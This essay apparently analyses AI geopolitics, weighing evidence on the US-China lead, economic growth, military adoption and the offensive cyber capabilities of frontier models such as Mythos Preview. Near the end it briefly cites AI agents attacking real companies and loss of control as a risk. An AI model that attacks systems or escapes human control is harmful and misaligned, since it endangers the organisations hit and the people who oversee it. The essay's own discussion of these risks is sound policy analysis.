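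Nearly all these estimates are under a year, which is too short to build the forces for a disarming nuclear strike. Whether the lead is three months or nine hardly matters for that purpose, but it matters much more for hacking, where the AI's owner could use a new ability at once. The true lead may be longer than any of these figures, because American companies don't release their strongest models straight away.

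The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how soon an ability reaches everyone else, including small states and criminals. Epoch AI estimates that this lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. On Epoch's index, however, scaling01's trend lines for China and the United States never meet, so neither projection deserves much weight.

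### Research, growth and military use

A lead of a few months would grow only if AI made AI research much faster for whoever was ahead. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, but that doesn't show how much faster their research is going. According to a reader's comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* forecasters assessed their own predictions and found that events overall had moved at about 65 percent of the pace they had forecast, but the boost AI gave to AI research was only 17 percent of what they had expected.

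That supports the general-purpose framing, though the figure is second-hand and may already be out of date. The companies have better data than anyone outside them. Lambert (2026) debated self-improving AI with JS Denain of Epoch AI in September, and wrote in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* that a big takeaway was how uncertain they both were.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). This is fast for a rich country but far below the growth that would bring economic dominance. If the United States kept it up while everyone else grew at 3 percent, it would take about 83 years to outproduce the rest of the world combined. Part of the growth came from building AI data centres, which count as output even if nobody has yet benefited from them.

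Productivity is a better measure of that gain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026) that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent in a year, which is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Someone who holds the general-purpose framing would predict growth like this in the early years of a new technology, but someone who expects strong AGI in 2030 would also predict it for 2026.

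Data on adoption by firms are weaker. The estimate that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI in late 2025 counts someone who asks it for a recipe the same as a programmer who uses it all day. The comment on Second Thoughts argues that the rapid growth of AI revenue should count for more than anecdotes about businesses struggling to use AI. Revenue does reflect how much customers use AI, though a few heavy users could account for a lot of it.

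Armed forces reveal less. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude supported American military operations in Iran while the Pentagon was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. So armed forces can quickly start using a commercial model in a war, but "support" could mean anything from summarising reports to choosing targets. The best public figure for the delay before military use is the Pentagon's goal of using new models within 30 days of release, though this is a target rather than a record of performance and applies only to software.

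Segal also puts the American share of the world's AI computing cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 percent, and China's at 15 percent. Kahl later estimated roughly 70 and 10 percent. The American total appears to have grown from five to seven times China's, but the two estimates may not measure the same thing, and smuggled or rented chips are hard to count.

| Indicator | Superweapon framing predicts | General-purpose framing predicts | Latest reading | Main weakness |
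|---|---|---|---|---|
| US lead over China | It grows as AI speeds up the leader's research | It stays short because rivals copy | About 3 months in early December 2026, with a warning of up to 9 | Depends on the benchmark and omits unreleased models |
| Closed models' lead over open ones | It grows as companies keep methods secret | It stays at a few months | About 4 months on average in 2026 | Largely repeats the lead over China |
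| Automation of AI research | Progress accelerates sharply | Gains are gradual and people remain a bottleneck | AI writes most of the code, but the boost to research was 17 percent of the *AI 2027* forecast | Companies hold the best data |
| Growth and productivity | Very fast growth in the leading country, if dominance comes through the economy | A modest rise over many years | Output up 4.3 percent (annual rate), productivity up 2.1 percent | Building data centres counts as growth |
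| Adoption by firms | It matters little to the outcome | It is slow and decides national power | 26.3 percent of working-age Americans in late 2025 | Counts users, not the work AI does |
| Adoption by armed forces | A few decisive systems | Many routine uses | Claude supported operations in Iran | One case, with few public details |
| Spread of computing power | It concentrates in the leading country | It spreads to many countries | United States 70–75 percent, China 10–15 percent | Estimates may measure different things |
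| Delay before military use | Weeks or months, even for decisive weapons | Years, because forces must reorganise | Pentagon target of 30 days | A target, and only for software |

Most of the readings fit the general-purpose framing better. The concentration of computing power is the main exception, though it could also reflect how new the technology is. A sharp acceleration in AI research would favour the superweapon framing more than any other change in the table, because it could lengthen the lead and shorten the delay before military use.

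### Hacking as a present test

Hacking is the closest thing to a current test of the superweapon framing because it is the fastest way to turn a new AI capability into an attack. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it shared with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026) says the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) calls on policymakers to treat the model as an urgent national security risk.

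In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a weakness in software and developing an exploit, a way to use that weakness to break in.

Mythos Preview was a clear advance in developing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found it seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

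The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for its models, so defenders were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that several AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

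Anthropic had exclusive access to this level of ability only briefly, partly by its own choice. Nine weeks after the announcement, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with filters against misuse. Rivals have taken longer. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview. A joint British and American test found it far behind the leading American models at developing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was still the best open-weight model at the task, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. CAISI cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability relied on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

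Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had the hacking ability that closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. Closed models' lead in hacking therefore seems somewhat longer than their average lead of four months across all abilities. According to a forecast by scaling01, Moonshot and Z.ai will match Mythos Preview's general ability at the end of December 2026 if the steepest Chinese trends continue, though the range of uncertainty extends into spring.

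A test outside the laboratory came in October. On the 21st, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Rubrik (2026), which sells security products, says attackers were testing exploits before a fix existed.

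Five days after the fixes, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026). This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that, after a difficult period, AI will help defenders find flaws first. It is weaker evidence about states, because an intelligence service that found such a flaw would tell nobody and might save it for a war, so one would expect no visible attacks whether or not any government has a powerful cyberweapon.

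The hacking evidence therefore supports part of each framing. One company made a sudden advance in a militarily useful skill, and its rivals needed months to follow. But the company used that time to help defenders. A government that had owned Mythos Preview and kept it secret would have had several months to attack software that nobody was hurrying to repair. Those attacks might have caused great damage, but they would not have disarmed a nuclear power.

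### How far one indicator should shift belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence should matter:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the superweapon framing ÷ chance of it under the general-purpose framing)

Suppose someone gives the superweapon framing a 20 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. They think a jump in hacking ability as large as Mythos Preview's had a 60 percent chance of happening in 2026 if that framing is right, and a 30 percent chance if the general-purpose framing is right. Because 60 is twice 30, the jump doubles the odds to 2 to 4, and their belief should rise from 20 to 33 percent. Someone who thinks the jump was 50 percent likely if the general-purpose framing is right should move only from 20 to 23 percent. People who agree about what Mythos Preview did can therefore disagree about what it implies, and they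 would argue more productively if they wrote down these percentages beforehand.

The British institute also found that Mythos Preview was much better at long simulated attacks. This finding overlaps with the earlier evidence, because it describes the same model and Epoch's index already includes results from the institute's simulations. Someone who knows about the jump should therefore expect a good result in the simulations under either framing, perhaps with chances of 90 and 80 percent. The second finding should then raise their belief only from 33 to 36 percent. If it were independent and equally strong evidence, it would double the odds again and raise the belief to 50 percent.

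The same caution applies to estimates of the American lead, because they overlap. Mozilla quotes Epoch's average, scaling01 uses Epoch's index, and the best open models are mostly Chinese. Five articles that report a gap of a few months may therefore contain little more information than two. Economic figures also overlap, because spending on data centres raises both growth and the American share of computing power.

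### Predictions that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their Knight First Amendment Institute essay partly so that people could check whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. They predict that adoption will stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, from criminal risk to insurance claims, and found that most organisations still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A court system that let a newly released model decide who got bail, or a hospital that let one prescribe drugs without a doctor, would be evidence against their prediction.

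They also predict that the automation of AI research will rise gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement takes off, and that a growing share of human jobs will involve specifying and supervising AI's work. Their most specific predictions concern forecasting and persuasion. They reason that chance limits how well anyone can forecast events such as elections, and that good forecasters are already near the limit. For persuasion, the test is whether AI can get people to act against their own interests. An experiment in which a chatbot talks someone into giving a £20 bonus to charity would be weak evidence, because people often give to charity anyway.

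*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, argues that these two predictions have already failed or soon will. This is hard to judge because Narayanan and Kapoor, by their own admission, have not decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience. Even if the predictions clearly failed, that would be stronger evidence against their view of AI's limits than for the superweapon framing. A state with excellent AI forecasters would have better warning of a rival's plans, but it would still have to find the rival's submarines.

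In the Asterisk essay, they and the *AI 2027* forecasters both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction now looks wrong, because AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics more than two years before that date. Both sides also said they would not be surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. An AI that proves theorems but makes mistakes on airline websites would fit the idea of uneven progress, and would be a reason not to treat failures at everyday tasks as proof that dangerous abilities are far away.

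The joint essay reports an effort to develop measures that could tell its two futures apart in advance. Useful measures might include how much faster a laboratory improves its models with AI's help than without it, or how long its systems can work on research before a person has to correct them.

### Signs that come too late

Some of the most convincing evidence would arrive too late for governments to act on it. A successful disarming strike would prove the superweapon framing correct, but the target would already have lost. Explosive growth would be nearly as late a sign, because the leader would already have built the factories it requires. Productivity figures come out weeks after each quarter ends, and several quarters may pass before a real change stands out from ordinary variation.

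Public releases can also lag behind what laboratories have internally. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. That delay is tolerable at the present pace of progress. But if AI were speeding up research tenfold, six weeks would bring about as much progress as 14 months do now, and the public would be debating a model far behind the laboratory's latest.

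Both sides in the Asterisk essay agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. They want companies to disclose their safety methods, any serious incidents and trends in their models' abilities, and want governments to employ people who can interpret the information.

Early signs bring more false alarms than later ones. A laboratory might report that its research had doubled in speed for three months, only for the research to slow down again. A government could respond in proportion, for example by sending inspectors after the first report and delaying the next training run only if the acceleration continued. It would have to agree on these steps in advance, because drafting rules after the acceleration started might use up most of the available time.

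### Planning for several futures

A government cannot wait for the indicators to agree. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, propose a way to plan without knowing which framing is right. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, ask three questions:

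- Will AI progress accelerate to superintelligence, or level off with uneven abilities?
- Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on adoption and imitation?

Two possible answers to each of the three questions make eight possible worlds. In World One, AI reaches superintelligence, breakthroughs are hard to copy and China is racing. This is close to the superweapon framing, and Washington might consider a new Manhattan Project, the tightest chip controls it could enforce and an agreement with Beijing on mutual restraint. In World Eight, AI levels off, copying is easy and China isn't racing. The contest would resemble the one over 5G mobile networks, and the United States would concentrate on spreading its own systems abroad.

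Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to test each policy against the world they think most likely, then hedge against the worst worlds, even if those seem improbable. Intelligence agencies would track the pace of progress, the speed of copying and Chinese investment, and officials would revise the odds as these changed.

The three answers are not independent. Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 60 percent, the chance that copying is hard at 30 percent and the chance of an all-out Chinese race at 40 percent. Multiplying them gives World One a chance of about 7 percent. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, and self-improving AI could also make the leader harder to copy. If superintelligence raised the chance that copying is hard to 50 percent and the chance of an all-out Chinese race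 to 70 percent, World One would have a 21 percent chance.

Policies that help in most scenarios are the easiest to choose. Sullivan and Feldman's list of these covers computing power, energy, advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people and cooperation with allies. Chip controls are a harder choice because their value depends on why copying is easy. They achieve almost nothing if China can make its own chips, but may still slow China down if its companies mainly copy American methods.

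Sullivan and Feldman also ask whether a government could reverse each policy. It can loosen a chip control within months, although a rival may by then have invested in replacements. Releasing the weights of the strongest models can't be reversed, so it fails this test even for someone who thinks World Eight is the most likely. Starting a Manhattan Project by mistake would be expensive, but officials could cheaply draft the laws and security plans for one in case they needed them.

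The scheme has weaknesses. Sullivan helped run the administration that introduced the chip controls, so he is partly judging his own policies. Several of the worlds include loss of control as a risk to manage, but Sullivan and Feldman would wait until superintelligence seemed within reach before asking separately whether it was beneficial or dangerous. AI agents' attacks on real companies in the summer of 2026 give officials good reason to ask that question now.

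Evidence as of early December 2026 suggests that rivals can copy most advances within months and that China isn't clearly racing. That leaves World Eight and World Four, which differ only in whether AI reaches superintelligence. The two would look much the same until AI research accelerated. In World Four, the United States would then have a brief lead and need to decide whether to use it to try to stop others from catching up, or to strengthen its own and its allies' defences before others catch up.
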